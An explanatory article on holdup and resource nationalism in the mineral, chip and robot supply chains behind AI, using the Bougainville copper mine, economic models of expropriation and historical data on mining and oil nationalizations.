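# Holdup and resource nationalism in the supply chains of AI hardware and robots

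## What are holdup and resource nationalism?

Holdup, in economics, means demanding better terms from a party that has already made an investment it cannot move or reuse elsewhere. Resource nationalism is action by a state to gain more control over, or more income from, the natural resources on its territory. The two often occur together where a foreign company has built a mine. Both matter for artificial intelligence because the chips, data centres and robots it depends on are built from minerals that are mined, refined and made into parts on the territory of particular states. *Summary Report* (Carayannis, Kane and colleagues, 2025), an account of a workshop at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, names copper, cobalt, lithium, rare earths and gallium as minerals that AI infrastructure needs and that are already subject to resource nationalism.

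The Panguna copper mine, on the Pacific island of Bougainville, is an older case. In June 1967 the Australian administration of what is now Papua New Guinea signed an agreement with Bougainville Copper, a company controlled by an Australian mining group. According to Paliwala's *The Bougainville Agreement*, the company would pay no tax for three years, after which its rate would rise slowly to 50%, and a fifth of its mining income would be exempt for the life of the project. In *Letter, Barnes To Mawby*, the Australian minister, Barnes (1967), reassured the company that the agreement guaranteed a royalty of 1¼% for 42 years. Construction ran from 1969 to 1972, according to Regan's *Bougainville*. In 1974 the government of Papua New Guinea, by then self-governing but not yet independent, asked for new terms. Company officials replied that "a deal is a deal", but gave way by October. The New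 Zealand Press Association's *Bougainville Copper will get 15 p.c. return* reported that the tax holiday and the exemption were gone, and that the company would pay a 70% tax on profits above $87.2 million, a threshold meant to leave it a 15% return on capital after tax. The mine kept producing until 1989, when a violent conflict with local causes closed it.

### Sunk cost and holdup of investors

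In 1967 the company could have refused the terms and invested in another deposit. By 1974 its investment was a sunk cost, meaning money spent on an asset that the owner cannot recover by selling or moving it. An open pit has no value away from its ore, so the company could either leave and lose nearly everything or stay and accept a smaller share. Only Papua New Guinea, as the host state (the state on whose territory the mine stood), could give it permission to stay.

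*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) analyzes the problem in ordinary business contracts, using the example of a printer who installs a press for a publisher. The publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 for the press. The press would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere, and a second publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500 a day to use it. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can cut the payment to a little over $3,500 without losing the printer, who then loses almost $2,000 a day. If there were no second publisher, the payment could fall to about $2,500 before the printer would remove the press, and the loss would be $3,000 a day. A mine is in this worse position because no second state governs the same ground. In a footnote,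 Klein and colleagues called the relevance to investment in "opportunistic" countries "painfully obvious".

A host state holds up an investor when it takes value from a firm that has sunk capital on its territory. This differs from taxing resource rent, which is what a deposit earns above all costs of extraction, including a normal return on capital. The printer in the example earns nothing above costs and can still lose up to $3,000 a day to holdup. If a host state takes only resource rent, the investor does as well as it would have elsewhere, and in principle would have built the mine anyway. If the state also takes the revenue meant to pay back the investment in the pit and machinery, the mine may well keep running, because sales still cover wages and fuel, but no investor who had foreseen this would have built there.

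The 1974 terms on Bougainville look closer to a tax on resource rent, since the 70% rate began only after the mine had earned a 15% return. How close they were depends on whether 15% was high enough, which is hard to judge. Mining companies pay for many prospects that fail, so a successful mine has to earn more than a normal return for the business as a whole to be worth running.

Duncan (2006), *Price or politics?*, a study of mining in developing countries, defines expropriation as any act by which a country gains a greater share of an investment's output than the original contract gave it. This includes seizing the mine or its equipment, forcing the company to sell shares to the government or to local citizens, and raising taxes on the investment, but not economy-wide tax increases. This definition is more useful than the usual one, outright seizure, because a government can take the same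 profits in any of these ways. On Bougainville, the company came to accept that the state should have more of the revenue, but wanted the state to buy more shares to get it. The Chief Minister, Michael Somare, preferred a tax, for which the state did not have to pay.

Under Duncan's definition, changing a contract can still be expropriation if the company signs the new terms, because the original contract is the one that matters. The signature is also weak evidence that the company agreed freely. Paliwala, who taught law at the University of Papua New Guinea, argued at the time that the country's legislature could amend or repeal the 1967 agreement by an ordinary act, regardless of its terms on the company's consent. He thought the real obstacles to expropriation were political, including the risk that Australia would cut its aid.

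### Holdup of buyers

The printer can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that cannot print tonight loses tomorrow's sales, and Klein and colleagues observed that a threat to pull out the press is credible even when it is illegal, because the damage comes well before any court can act. They thought this might explain why newspaper publishers generally own their presses while book publishers, who can wait for another printer, generally do not.

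A state holds up buyers when it withholds an input, or sets conditions on it, after they have built plants and designs that need it. The sunk cost is then abroad, in the buyers' factories. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) treats this as geopolitical coercion and adds that South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. The chemicals were manufactured goods, so this was holdup without resource nationalism. Resource nationalism can also occur without holdup, as when a state writes a high tax into a mining licence before any digging has begun.

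A state may have power over foreign investors but none over buyers. Papua New Guinea could take a larger share of Panguna's profits in 1974, but it could hardly have squeezed copper users, who could buy from Chile, Peru, Zambia or Zaire. Japan did not need foreign-owned plants on its soil to put pressure on South Korea. Power over investors depends on how much foreigners have sunk in the territory, while power over buyers depends on how long they would need to find or build a replacement. The Democratic Republic of the Congo may have some power over both, since foreign companies work its mines and most of the world's cobalt comes from them. But Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economic study of the AI supply chain, finds that most cobalt is refined in China. The buyers Congo could squeeze directly are therefore largely refiners, and China supplies the makers of finished goods.

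Export restrictions can be used to hold up investors or foreign buyers, and the wording of a rule often does not reveal which. A ban on raw ore exports, for example, holds up a mining company that has already built its pit, because the company must either sell to local smelters at whatever price they offer or sink more capital in the country by building its own smelter. If smelters abroad were designed for that particular ore, the ban also holds up buyers. The Bougainville agreement seems intended to protect investors from such restrictions. Paliwala read its clause against expropriation as broad enough to cover them, along with excess-profits taxes.

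A quota, which caps the quantity that may leave the country, has a more ambiguous effect on the mining company. The company sells less, but if the state supplies enough of the world market, the price rises, and a company with a generous allocation could come out ahead while its customers pay more. Licences give officials the most discretion, because they can approve one shipment and refuse the next, single out one country, or ask for information in return. Akimitsu recounts how China placed gallium, a metal used in some chips, under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Controls can also cover more than the material. Those that China announced for lithium-ion batteries in October 2025 included technologies and equipment, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). A buyer who cannot get the equipment will take longer to build a replacement supply.

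### The case for resource nationalism

In holdup theory, the host state is mainly a party that breaks its agreements. Resource nationalists argue instead that the resource belonged to the country's people all along and that the contract may never have been fair.

The main legal expression of that claim is the UN General Assembly's *Permanent sovereignty over natural resources* (1962), usually known as Resolution 1803. The United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources* traces the resolution to debates about development and self-determination, and to a 1952 Chilean proposal that a people's right to self-determination should include control of its natural wealth. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. The resolution declared that "peoples and nations" have a right to permanent sovereignty over their resources, for the sake of national development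 and the well-being of the people. Paragraph 4 allows a state to nationalise property on grounds of public utility, security or national interest, but requires it to pay the owner "appropriate compensation" under its own rules and international law.

Paragraph 8 of the resolution requires good faith towards investment agreements "freely entered into by or between sovereign States". But the preamble leaves open what obligations new states have regarding property acquired under colonial rule. That left the status of the Bougainville agreement unsettled, because a colonial administration had signed it. Paliwala argued that an independent Papua New Guinea would not be bound under international law unless it chose to affirm the agreement.

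The word "appropriate" was also vague. Paliwala calculated what the company might be owed if the state seized the mine. Western governments counted lost future profits, which came to $720 million at an assumed $20 million a year for the remaining 36 years. That figure is high because it doesn't discount future profits to their present value. Many African and Asian governments started from the capital invested and subtracted past profits they considered excessive, which gave a total of under $100 million.

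The complaint about unfair contracts also has an economic basis, regardless of who signed them. Duncan points out that many early agreements gave the host state its income through export taxes, and that when mineral prices rose, investors' profits rose far more than the tax did. Suppose a mine sells $100 million of copper a year and spends $80 million producing it. At Bougainville's royalty rate of 1¼%, the state receives $1.25 million. If the price doubles and costs stay the same, the royalty doubles to $2.5 million, while profit before royalty rises from $20 million to $120 million. The state also received dividends from its one-fifth stake in Bougainville Copper, but the low royalty and a tax holiday help explain why the deal looked bad in a boom.

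Investors can reasonably reply that the mine would not have been built without the easy terms, and that no government would have refunded them if copper prices had collapsed. Both positions can be right about the same mine. Calling something holdup describes the bargaining position but doesn't settle whether the outcome is just.

Sovereignty over a resource also doesn't settle who inside the country should benefit from it. According to Regan's figures, the national government received 61% of the Panguna mine's cash revenues between 1972 and 1989, private investors 33%, the provincial government 4% and the local landowners a little over 1%. Many Bougainvilleans saw the mine as imposed on them for the benefit of the rest of the country.

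The International Institute for Environment and Development notes that people have traditionally explained resource nationalism by rising prices or a backlash against former colonial powers. It also applies the term to consuming countries that try to secure resources abroad. That makes the term very broad, and the narrower sense, limited to resources on a state's own territory, is easier to work with.

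### From ore to data centre and robot

Akimitsu divides the minerals in the data-centre supply chain into those that go into the chips, such as silicon, gallium and tungsten, and those used to power, build and cool the data centres, such as copper, cobalt, graphite and rare earths. Most need processing before they can be used. Smelters make silicon metal from quartz, one of the most common minerals. Gallium has no ore of its own, and refiners recover it as a by-product of making alumina, the material from which smelters make aluminium. A state can therefore gain a strong position in a metal by building refineries, even without unusually rich deposits.

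Chips come next. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), large American companies such as NVIDIA design most of them, mostly Asian firms run the fabrication plants, and both American and Asian firms make the memory. Packaging plants then combine the processor and memory into one working part. Other firms mount these parts on boards, fit the boards into server racks, and install the racks in a data centre, which needs a large, steady supply of electricity.

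Robots depend on magnets made from rare earths, a group of metals, some of which make very strong permanent magnets. The IEA describes how miners extract the ore and processors crush it, concentrate the useful minerals, and separate the mixture into individual oxides. This separation is the technical core of the business. The oxides become metals, the metals become alloy powders, and the powders become magnets. The magnets go into electric motors, which, usually with gears, make up the actuators that move a robot's joints. Robots also need batteries, sensors and chips, so the robot supply chain joins the chip supply chain before the robot is finished.

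Bethel, Christensen and colleagues report in *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (2026) that even robots assembled in the United States rely largely on foreign motors, sensors and wiring, and that nobody in the country winds the actuators for humanoid robots. They also warn that switching suppliers can seem to end this reliance when it doesn't, because the new supplier may depend on foreign parts several steps further back. A buyer worried about holdup may therefore have no dealings with the state that has the power to stop production.

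Every link in these supply chains is in some state's territory, and very often a company from another state owns it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a study from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements. For each country, it records which elements are supplied by companies headquartered there and which are produced on its territory, whoever the producer is. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one is produced in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, but four are produced in Vietnam, including the assembly and testing of chips. Liu and Turobov caution that neither connection by itself establishes government control.

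A government's power to hold up a company depends on whether it hosts the company's plant or its headquarters. A state that hosts the plant can tax it, seize it or stop its exports, while one that hosts only the headquarters has no direct power over the plant but can restrict whom the company supplies. Liu's example is the American ban on China's access to chip-design software. The company's owner may be in a third country. Boston Dynamics, the robot maker, has its headquarters and most of its operations in the United States but belongs to Hyundai of South Korea. Vietnam could raise the tax on a foreign-owned chip-testing plant tomorrow, much as Papua New Guinea did with its mine, but the owner would decide abroad, under another government's law, whether to build its next plant in Vietnam.

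## Why would a government break a deal it gains from keeping?

If Vietnam raised the tax on that plant, it would collect more this year but might lose the next plant. A government that wants future investment seems to have good reason to keep its word, yet Papua New Guinea rewrote its copper agreement after seven years. Economists explain such cases with a theory they first developed for ordinary firms.

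### Incomplete contracts and ownership

A business that fears holdup can rely on a court to enforce its contract, or on the other side's fear of losing future business. Klein and colleagues thought that much of the protection comes from the fear of lost business, because litigation is expensive and nobody can list every contingency in advance. In their example, the press owner can claim a breakdown or the publisher can claim a bad year for newspapers, and either excuse is hard to disprove. A more specialized asset makes such excuses more profitable and makes it more likely that one party will buy the other. Fear of holdup is costly even when holdup never happens. A publisher may pay for a standby press, and a printer may choose a less suitable machine because other customers could use it.

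Oliver Williamson made a similar argument in 1979. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, sum up the shared view that holdup is likely when an investment is worth less outside the relationship than inside it and the contract does not settle who gets the difference. But they thought this view was incomplete. If a merger always prevented holdup, any firm could gain by buying its supplier, keeping the old owner on as manager and paying that manager the subsidiary's profit, and nothing would limit the size of firms. The old owner is also just as self-interested after becoming an employee, so it isn't obvious what the merger changes.

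Grossman and Hart define ownership as holding the residual rights of control, which are the powers to decide whatever a contract does not cover. A change of ownership therefore changes who makes those decisions. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book, the book sells well, and the contract has no clause on a second printing. The owner of the press then decides whether to print more.

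In their model, two managers first make investments that no contract can describe, such as the effort of setting up a well-run plant. They bargain later, once it is clear what needs doing. Because bargaining costs nothing in the model, they always agree on the efficient choice, so the second printing goes ahead whoever owns the press. But the owner gets more of the gain, because the owner can refuse to print. Both managers foresee this when they invest, so the one without control has less reason to make an effort whose return will partly go to the other. Buying a supplier therefore strengthens the buyer's incentives and weakens the supplier's, and it makes sense only if the buyer's improvement is worth more than the supplier's loss.

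Hart wrote his next article on the subject with Moore, whose *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986* dates it to 1990. The article treats ownership as the power to exclude people from an asset. On this view, a supplier whose skills are useless without a particular machine depends on whoever controls access to it, even if the supplier owns many other assets.

### When one party is a state

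Grossman and Hart take ownership of a machine to cover every use that the owner has not signed away and "that the government or some other party has not taken by force". This exception matters far more for a foreign-owned mine than for a deal between a printer and a publisher, because the mine's host state makes the property law and can take back rights it has sold.

Even a government that wants to bind itself may be unable to. Jaakkola, Spiro and van Benthem (2016), in *Finders, Keepers?*, cite an Israeli Supreme Court ruling against a government promise to gas companies that the law would not change for ten years. Paliwala saw the same principle in Papua New Guinea, where the legislature could repeal the Bougainville agreement by an ordinary act.

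A company cannot solve this problem through a merger either, because it cannot buy a state. The state can buy or seize the mine, which ends its conflict with the company. But by Grossman and Hart's reasoning, state ownership also weakens the incentives of the people who know how to run the mine. The company's engineers have little reason to look for better ore if someone else will own it.

The company's bargaining position also weakens with time, as it did on Bougainville once the company had built the mine. Raymond Vernon called this pattern the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and economists at first applied it only to natural resources. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) notes that others have doubted whether it holds for manufacturing. In the Mexican car industry, for example, local businesses came to depend on the foreign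 manufacturers and lobbied for them, so the manufacturers may have gained power over time.

A company that expects to lose its bargaining power, as in Vernon's pattern, should not invest, yet many companies do. Thomas and Worrall explain this with a self-enforcing agreement, a deal that no court can enforce and that each side keeps only because it expects to lose more by breaking it. Such an agreement can work only if it has no known last period. If both sides knew which period would be the last, the state would confiscate everything in that period, and the company, foreseeing this, would not invest then. The state would then have nothing to protect by behaving well in the period before, and the same reasoning would rule out investment in every earlier period.

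In each period of Thomas and Worrall's model, the company invests, luck partly determines the output, and the state either accepts an agreed payment or confiscates the whole output. If it confiscates, the company never invests there again. The state therefore keeps the deal as long as

payment now + present value of future payments ≥ all of this period's output.

In their simple example, the efficient investment is 1 and the output is either 0 or 4, with equal chances. The average output is 2, which leaves an average profit of 1. Even if the company hands over all of this profit, the state gets only 2 in a good period, when it could confiscate 4. It will keep the deal only if the future is worth at least another 2 to it, which means valuing next period's income at two-thirds or more of today's. If the state is less patient, the company has to invest less than the efficient amount so that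 there is less to take.

The parties can do better than a fixed annual split by delaying payments to the state. As the promised payments come closer, the state has more to lose by breaking the deal, and the company can safely invest more. In the best agreement, investment starts low and rises, while the state receives nothing until investment has nearly reached its peak. Thomas and Worrall show that this holds even if the state is somewhat impatient for its money. The published version, *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (1994), presents the company's falling returns as an extension of Vernon's observation.

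So a shift of income towards the host state need not mean anyone has broken a promise. The original Bougainville agreement roughly followed this pattern, with a tax holiday and then a slowly rising rate. But Thomas and Worrall had manufacturing in mind, where a company keeps investing and can stop at any time. A copper company invests most of its money before the first sale, so it has much less to withhold later.

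### The seizure condition

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows when a state would seize a mine. Let V be the present value of the project's surplus, meaning future sales minus running costs, once the company has built the mine. Let t be the state's agreed share of V, and e the fraction of V that the state could keep if it ran the mine itself. L is the value of the future investment it would lose, plus any sanctions. The state seizes the mine when

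(e − t) × V > L.

Suppose the state's agreed share is 40% (t = 0.4) but it could keep 70% by running the mine itself (e = 0.7), and suppose L is $900 million. The table shows what happens at two values of V, such as those before and after a rise in the copper price.

| $ million | V = 2,000 | V = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| State's income if it honours the deal | 800 | 1,600 |
| State's income if it seizes the mine | 1,400 | 2,800 |
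| Gain from seizure, before penalties | 600 | 1,200 |
| Penalties (L) | 900 | 900 |
| Decision | Honours | Seizes |

The state breaks the deal once V reaches 3,000, where the gain is exactly 900. This threshold depends heavily on e. Tomz and Wright (2008) observe in *Sovereign Theft* that a project can continue without the foreign company once local workers have learned to run it, but loses much of its value if it needs a regular supply of parts or managers from the parent company. If the state could keep only 50% of V, it would honour the deal until V reached 9,000.

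The example's result depends on L staying fixed while V doubles. If the copper price rises permanently, the next mine is also worth more to the state, so L should rise too. If L doubled along with V, to 1,800, the state would still honour the deal. The state is most tempted to break the deal when existing mines gain more value than the investment it might attract later, as in a boom that people expect to end soon, or in a country whose best deposits already have mines.

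Seizure is also wasteful. At V = 4,000, the state collects 2,800 and pays 900 in penalties, which leaves it with 1,900 and the company with nothing. If they instead agreed to raise the state's share from 40% to 50%, each would get 2,000. Any share above 47.5% would leave the state better off than seizure, and the company should prefer almost any deal to losing the mine.

Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, show why such a deal can fail. In their model of a government and a foreign oil company, nationalization happens when oil prices are high, even though it is inefficient. In an earlier version, *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, they argue that this happens because the government cannot credibly promise to leave the company alone and the company cannot credibly promise to pay high taxes. In the example, the company might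 agree to 50% under threat and find ways to pay less once the threat has passed, so a government that can seize the mine today may not want to wait. The two sides can sometimes overcome this problem, as Papua New Guinea and Bougainville Copper did when they agreed on new terms in 1974.

The larger loss may come before anyone has built anything. Suppose the mine costs 1,000 to build, and V is equally likely to turn out to be 2,000 or 4,000. If the state always honoured the 40% deal, the company would expect 1,800 and the state 1,200. But the company knows that the state would seize the mine at 4,000, so it has an even chance of getting 1,200 or nothing. That average of 600 is less than the cost of building, so the company doesn't build and the state gets no income. Offering the company a bigger share makes seizure more tempting, and if the state's share fell below 25%, it would seize the mine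 even at V = 2,000.

A government can break a deal it gains from because its alternatives change after it signs. At signing, it compares 1,200 from the deal with nothing, and would gladly give up the power to seize the mine. Once the mine is running and the price has doubled, it compares 1,600 from keeping the deal with 1,900 from seizing the mine. If both sides could commit in advance to a 50% share at the higher value, the company would expect 1,600 and the government 1,400, and the mine would go ahead.

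### Opportunism and desperation

The example assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the government in every year, so only a rich mine is worth seizing, which is the opportunistic case. In *Direct Investment*, a revision of a 1991 article, Cole and English allow money to matter more in bad years. A government may then seize a mine out of desperation because it badly needs the money, even though low output leaves less to take.

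Which case applies depends on the government's aversion to risk. Tomz and Wright write the condition for seizure as

U(Y) > U((1 − s)Y) + P,

where Y is the country's output, s is the investor's share of it, P is the benefit of honouring the contract, and U is the satisfaction that the government gets from a given income. They use a standard formula in which one number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, governs how quickly extra income loses its value.

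Suppose the investor's share is half, and output is 100 in a good year and 25 in a bad one. With a risk-aversion coefficient of ½, a government gets twice as much satisfaction from seizing the investor's share in the good year as in the bad one. With a coefficient of 2, a more risk-averse government gets four times as much in the bad year, even though it takes 12.5 instead of 50. At exactly 1, the satisfaction gained is the same in both years. In Tomz and Wright's simulations, the probability of expropriation falls as the coefficient rises towards 1 and increases again beyond it.

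A government owes its lenders the same amount in good years and bad, so the temptation to default is always greatest in bad times. By contrast, a mining company that takes a share of profits gets less in a slump, which relieves the government when it is short of money. Tomz and Wright find that default is more likely than expropriation for most levels of risk aversion.

In these models, opportunism and desperation are easy to tell apart, partly because the foreign project and the national economy rise and fall together. A real country can have a budget crisis while the copper price is high, which gives its government both motives at once. It would then be hard to tell from the date of a seizure alone which motive was behind it, although Duncan finds that mining expropriations cluster in price booms, as opportunism would predict.

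### Tax cycles

Thomas and Worrall's agreement holds because the company would leave for good. Jaakkola and colleagues object that oil and mining companies often come back, or others take their place. Conoco left Venezuela after the nationalization of the 1970s and had returned by 1996. Bolivia seized Standard Oil's assets in 1937, and when it offered better terms in 1955, Gulf Oil came instead. If companies can't stay away, the penalty for seizure is smaller and the state may repeat it. Jaakkola and colleagues model this with four assumptions:

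- Governments cannot commit to a tax rate for more than a few years.
- Companies cannot commit to leaving a country for good after it changes the terms.
- Mines last longer than the government's commitment, so old and new mines operate side by side.
- Governments tax old and new mines at the same rate.

A government in this position can tax old mines heavily without losing them, since their owners can't recover the money they spent building them. But the same tax discourages companies from exploring for new deposits. If there are many old mines, the government prefers a high tax, and few new mines open. The next government then has little to tax, so it cuts the rate to attract investment. Once that investment has produced many mines again, the tax goes back up. Companies foresee this cycle, and it does not depend on anyone making a mistake.

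Suppose each mine yields 60% of its output in the period it opens and 40% in the next, and companies value next period's income at half of today's. In the basic model, where the government cares only about current revenue, a country with no mines starts with a tax of 57%. Once mines have opened, it raises the tax to 76% in the next period. The tax then falls to 70%, rises to 72% and settles near 71%. All of these rates are above 50%, the rate that would raise the most revenue from new mines in a one-period version of the model.

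These swings fade within a few periods, so the model can explain a century of them only if new disturbances keep occurring. A large discovery or a jump in prices can start another cycle. Jaakkola and colleagues argue that prices are not the main driver, and Bolivia's history partly supports this. The seizures of 1937 and 1969 did not coincide with high oil prices, and Bolivia did not expropriate when prices soared in the 1970s. Gulf's production had grown fast before 1969, and gas production was growing fast when protesters demanded nationalization in 2003. After Bolivia raised taxes and nationalized some foreign assets, it had trouble attracting the investment it needed to meet its export obligations, so it softened its terms. By June 2011, fifteen foreign companies had signed exploration contracts.

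The model also predicts high taxes on slow-yielding projects and low taxes on quickly depleted ones. A company planning a slow project cares mostly about future taxes, which the current government does not control. A high tax today therefore does little to discourage it, so each government sets a high rate. If a mine yields 90% of its output in the first period instead of 60%, the tax in the illustration settles near 54% instead of 71%. If all the output comes after the government's commitment has run out, the tax is 100% and nobody explores. Jaakkola and colleagues give deep offshore and Arctic drilling as examples of slow projects and shale oil as a fast one. A copper mine that takes years to open and decades to exhaust would also be a slow project.

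What counts as slow also depends on how long the government can commit. If it can commit for twenty years instead of five, its promise covers more of a mine's output, and the country should have lower taxes and more exploration.

If companies look only at how many mines already exist, a patient government, meaning one that cares about future revenue, has longer-lasting cycles than an impatient one. It can escape these cycles if companies also consider whether it has kept the deal, so that they invest heavily while the tax stays at 50% but expect the old cycle to return after a single breach. A patient enough government will then keep the tax at 50%. It may still raise the tax if the country starts with a very large stock of mines, because the immediate gain is too great.

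The cycles also depend on the assumption that every mine pays the same tax rate. In the model, a government that taxed old mines at 100% and new ones at a low rate would end the cycles and collect more revenue. Jaakkola and colleagues find this highly unusual in practice, and suggest the reason is that old mines need continued investment and seizing them would frighten new investors. This explanation is reasonable, but it partly relies on governments' concern for their reputation, which the model otherwise plays down.

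### Politics, fairness and uncertain penalties

All of these models treat the government as a single decision-maker with steady aims. In Bolivia, President Carlos Mesa raised taxes on foreign oil and gas companies, but many people wanted full nationalization, and protests forced him to resign in 2005. A president in that position may seize an asset to stay in office even if the country loses by it. Tomz and Wright note that seizing a foreign project can bring a direct political benefit where nationalist feeling is strong. In the worked example, this benefit would lower L, perhaps below zero.

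Companies have often blamed expropriation on politics rather than prices. Duncan cites a 1970s survey of executives at 233 American companies, whose most common explanation for expropriation was a change in both leaders and political and social ideology. Corruption may be another cause. *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation*, a paper from the Bank of Canada, reports that stronger protections for foreign investors were associated with more expropriation between 1990 and 2014, but only in countries with a reputation for high corruption. It attributes this to officials making illicit deals under contracts that the public cannot see. The models above cannot produce this result because they do not include bribery.

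They also leave out ideas of fairness, which laboratory experiments suggest are important. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) tested with human volunteers. A seller can spend €8 to adapt a product, which raises its value to one buyer from €10 to €22. The buyer then names a price, and the seller can only accept or refuse. A selfish buyer would offer almost nothing, so in theory no seller adapts the product. In the experiment, the seller adapted it in 41.5% of pairs. The figure rose to 67.2% when a contract gave the buyer an option to buy at €15, although the buyer was free to ignore the option and name a lower price.

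Hoppe and Schmitz suggested that people treat a contract as a reference point for what each side deserves, even if it has no legal force. Yao and colleagues had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, play the same game as human volunteers, with instructions to maximize profit. In 864 games where the buyer could name its own price, no seller adapted the product. Holdup theory predicted the models' behavior almost perfectly, but it predicted the volunteers' behavior rather badly.

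Experiments in which strangers play for a few euros are weak evidence of how a cabinet will treat a mining company. Still, if ministers and voters see the original contract as a fair benchmark, a government may keep the deal even when the seizure condition is met. The same sense of fairness can work against the company, without any change in V or L, if people come to see the contract as a colonial imposition or a boom makes the company's profits look indecent.

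The size of L is uncertain. Tomz and Wright report that scholars disagree substantially about how much a state loses by expropriating. One view is that investors punish the state by staying away, but an investor who was not a victim has a strong reason to go in if the country still has good projects. Another view is that investors stay away because they have learned something about the government, which requires no coordination. The loss then depends on how broadly they apply the lesson. If one breach ruined a government's reputation with both lenders and mining companies, we would expect it to default and expropriate at the same time, since the second breach would do no further damage. In Tomz and Wright's historical data, defaults and expropriations came in alternating waves, which suggests that investors draw narrower conclusions.

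Hajzler's *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* models some of this uncertainty with a penalty for seizure that is sometimes high and sometimes low. The penalty varies because foreign sanctions or voters' preferences can change after a company has invested, so a government that is usually safe for investors may be dangerous for a few years. Hajzler finds that very risky states can gain by selling mineral rights cheaply, because they are so short of capital that the extra investment is worth the higher chance of a costly seizure. This may be why companies return to countries that have expropriated before.

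Sanctions by the investor's home government are no more predictable. After Brazil nationalized a telephone company in 1962, the US Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to any country that seized American property and did not settle within six months. According to Thomas and Worrall, the United States used it only once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had taken over several American oil companies' local petrol distribution. With the aid already gone, Sri Lanka had little more to lose, and it responded by nationalizing virtually all the remaining petrol distributors.

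## When have states seized mines or rewritten their terms?

Between 1967 and 1974, Chile, Peru, Zaire and Zambia nationalized all or part of their foreign-owned copper mines. Duncan cites an estimate that producers with some state ownership supplied 2.5% of the world's copper exports in 1960 and 43% in 1970. Guinea, Guyana, Jamaica, Suriname and other developing countries that exported bauxite, the ore of aluminium, took similar steps in 1974 and 1975. States also nationalized oil. Çakır Melek (2014), in *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of "News"*, finds that more than half of the expropriations in a record covering 1922 to 2006 took place from 1970 to 1976.

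These governments had little in common politically, so their timing suggests a cause outside any one country. The obvious candidate is price.

### Price booms in seven minerals

Duncan studied seven minerals (bauxite, copper, lead, nickel, silver, tin and zinc) and, for each, the eight non-communist developing countries that exported the most between 1965 and 1975, 27 countries in all. He searched US Bureau of Mines yearbooks from 1960 to 2002 for cases where a government took more from a foreign-financed project than the contract allowed. In 2,408 combinations of mineral, country and year, he found 50 expropriations: 20 seizures, 12 forced increases in the state's shareholding and 18 tax rises.

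In one study, a boom year was one in which the mineral's real price was more than 150% of its average for the whole period. Governments expropriated in 10.1% of the boom-year observations and 1.5% of the others, so the risk was about seven times as high in a boom.

This evidence is thinner than the 2,408 observations suggest, because all eight exporters of a mineral face the same world price and each boom year therefore enters the data eight times. Duncan's percentages imply only about 21 boom years across all seven minerals. Bauxite had one, in which four of its eight exporters expropriated. Tin had six, with seven expropriations in total, while lead and zinc exporters expropriated nothing in their boom years. In all, 17 of the 50 expropriations came in booms. A very high price makes expropriation more likely but is clearly not necessary for it, since the other 33 came in years that Duncan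 doesn't class as booms.

The count by decade raises another difficulty for a pure price explanation.

| | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expropriations | 12 | 37 | 1 | 0 |
| Average real price (1960–2002 average = 1) | 1.03 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 0.67 |

Prices were slightly higher in the 1980s than in the 1960s, yet expropriations fell from 12 to one. (The one was of the Dominican Republic's nickel industry in 1987–88, after the nickel price had almost tripled.) Duncan concludes that governments had become less willing to expropriate at any given price. He may be right, but states already owned many of the mines by the 1980s. Duncan keeps every country in his sample for every year, whether or not it had any foreign mines left, so part of the decline may reflect there being fewer foreign mines to expropriate.

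Duncan also tested whether expropriation was linked to the political and economic crises that companies tended to blame. He found no link with a change of government, a constitutional upheaval or slow economic growth. Expropriation was also rarer when mineral prices were very low, which counts against desperation as the usual motive. Governments were more likely to expropriate in their first five years of independence. But 11 of the 27 countries became independent in the 1960s and 1970s, when expropriation was more common, and the link weakened once he allowed for those decades and for how democratic each country was.

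Duncan also found 11 expropriations in the same seven minerals in two rich countries, Australia and Canada, between 1960 and 1996. State or provincial governments carried out four of them. The expropriation rate was 9.3% in boom years and 1.33% in other years, almost identical to the rates in developing countries. When Canadian provinces raised taxes on copper, the federal government let companies write off part of the increase against federal tax, so the two levels of government were in effect competing for the same profits.

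### Oil nationalizations

States have nationalized oil producers too. In a summary on VoxEU, Guriev and colleagues count 73 nationalizations of foreign-owned producers between 1960 and 2002. They find that governments were more likely to nationalize in years when the oil price was above its long-run trend. Most of the cases date from the 1970s. Nationalizations almost stopped when the price fell in the 1980s, and returned when it rose again after 2000.

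The published version of their study runs to 2006. *Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk* (Wilson and Wright, 2015) used only the autocracies from that study's list, which left 61 nationalizations. Of these, 52 happened in the 1970s and none between 1981 and 2005. Eight countries account for 37 of the 61 entries. Ecuador appears six times, and Algeria, Kuwait and Nigeria five times each, because a government that took over its oil industry in stages counts once for every year in which it acted.

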